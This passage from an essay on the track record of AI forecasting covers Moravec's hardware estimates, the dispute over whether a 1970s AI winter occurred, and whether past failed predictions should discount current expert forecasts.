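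But Moravec misjudged who would pay. Grace (2015) points out that the date when human-level hardware matters depends partly on how much anyone will spend on it. Moravec thought machines with human-like abilities would be economical only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on shared data centres, because one trained model can serve millions of people.

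### Whether progress stopped in the 1970s

The lags may also have been long because work on AI nearly stopped. In the usual account, the first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980 and began with a report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who spent two months surveying the field in 1972. He divided it into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found some respectable work in automation and modelling but saw little reason to fund the robots. British academics and funders then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research not directly related to military needs.

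McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems. He also thought Lighthill had chosen a misleading comparison. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used ordinary engineering and outperformed pilots. McCarthy replied that radio signals guided the system to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unfamiliar dirt strip, which might have cows or potholes, would require AI.

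The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that there was a winter. His *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) reports that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, about 23 percent a year. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books. Haigh thinks the cuts mainly affected a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

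Membership measures interest rather than results. Muehlhauser quotes a recollection by the engineer Danny Hillis from Pamela McCorduck's history. Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, but when he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks. Haigh is probably right that the field grew, but that does not mean it came much closer to a human-level machine.

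An AI winter in the 1970s cannot explain most of the missed forecasts. Léon Dostert's deadline for machine translation passed in 1959 and the deadline for Simon's four forecasts passed in 1967, both before the winter is supposed to have begun. Even if all work had stopped from 1974 to 1980, that would account for only six years of delay, and the lags often exceeded forty years.

Haigh does accept that an AI winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. It followed the boom in expert systems such as XCON. Companies had bought these systems to save money on experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain them. Digital Equipment Corporation, which used XCON, had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. But research continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and Deep Blue, continuous dictation and the banks' handwriting readers appeared during this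 period.

### The argument from past failure

Experts have wrongly predicted before that human-level machines were coming soon, so people should distrust experts who predict it now. Lighthill was already making this argument in 1972. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such predictions against the results of earlier ones. His suspicion was justified, since both dates passed without such machines.

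He was less reliable about what machines could not do. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but 24 years later banks were using machines to read handwritten digits.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the argument more systematic by comparing newer forecasts with the failed ones in their collection. If the newer forecasts resemble the failed ones, there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

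Muehlhauser doubts that we can conclude much from such collections. In a closely related set of 65 forecasts, he found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only 19 from everyone else. People within a group influence one another, so 18 similar forecasts from the futurists are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones. The people who searched for the forecasts also had ties to some of the forecasters, and other searchers might have found a quite different set.

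He thinks people exaggerate the early hype, and he also argues that the record of failure is shorter than it seems. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The set of 65 contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. So the founders' forecasts did fail, but experts have not promised human-level machines in every decade.

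A bad record can be a reason to ignore a forecast, but it is not evidence that the opposite is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that human-level machines will arrive within ten years. If experts always say "soon", whatever the facts, hearing it again should leave the reader's estimate at 10 percent. If they say "soon" 90 percent of the time when such machines are near and 45 percent of the time when they are not, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 18 percent. And if experts were mostly quiet for decades and then became optimistic, their change of mind carries some information.

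Better forecasts were also possible at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the hype of the 1960s if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. He thinks that after more than 40 hours of study he would probably have sided with the much more cautious Claude Shannon and John Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

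In a January 2026 essay, Narayanan calls AI researchers' historical predictions "pretty bad" and concludes that society should rely less on prediction and more on adapting to technology that already exists. He thinks there is time to do so because inventions spread slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years before he wrote.

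That is sensible advice, but Narayanan makes a forecast too. He bases much of his writing on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, though he allows that he could be wrong. He described AI reasoning that could replace experts in law or scientific research as "very much unsolved". By the end of the year, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. His suggestion that machines struggle where nobody can quickly check their answers has held up better, since a computer can check a proof but not a legal argument.

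Recent progress also weakens the argument from past failure. A sceptic who said every year from 1957 that no machine would hold a good conversation within ten years would have been right for more than half a century, then wrong from about 2012, when advance warning would have been most useful. Forecasts are also no longer always too early, since Terence Tao's guess for the Riemann hypothesis was 24 years too late.

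The old forecasts are still a good reason to be wary of predictions about physical work, where robots have missed every predicted date for doing what an ordinary person can. But Narayanan cautions against taking comfort from that. Computer vision was once a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until its performance improved sharply in about 2012. The main ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s.
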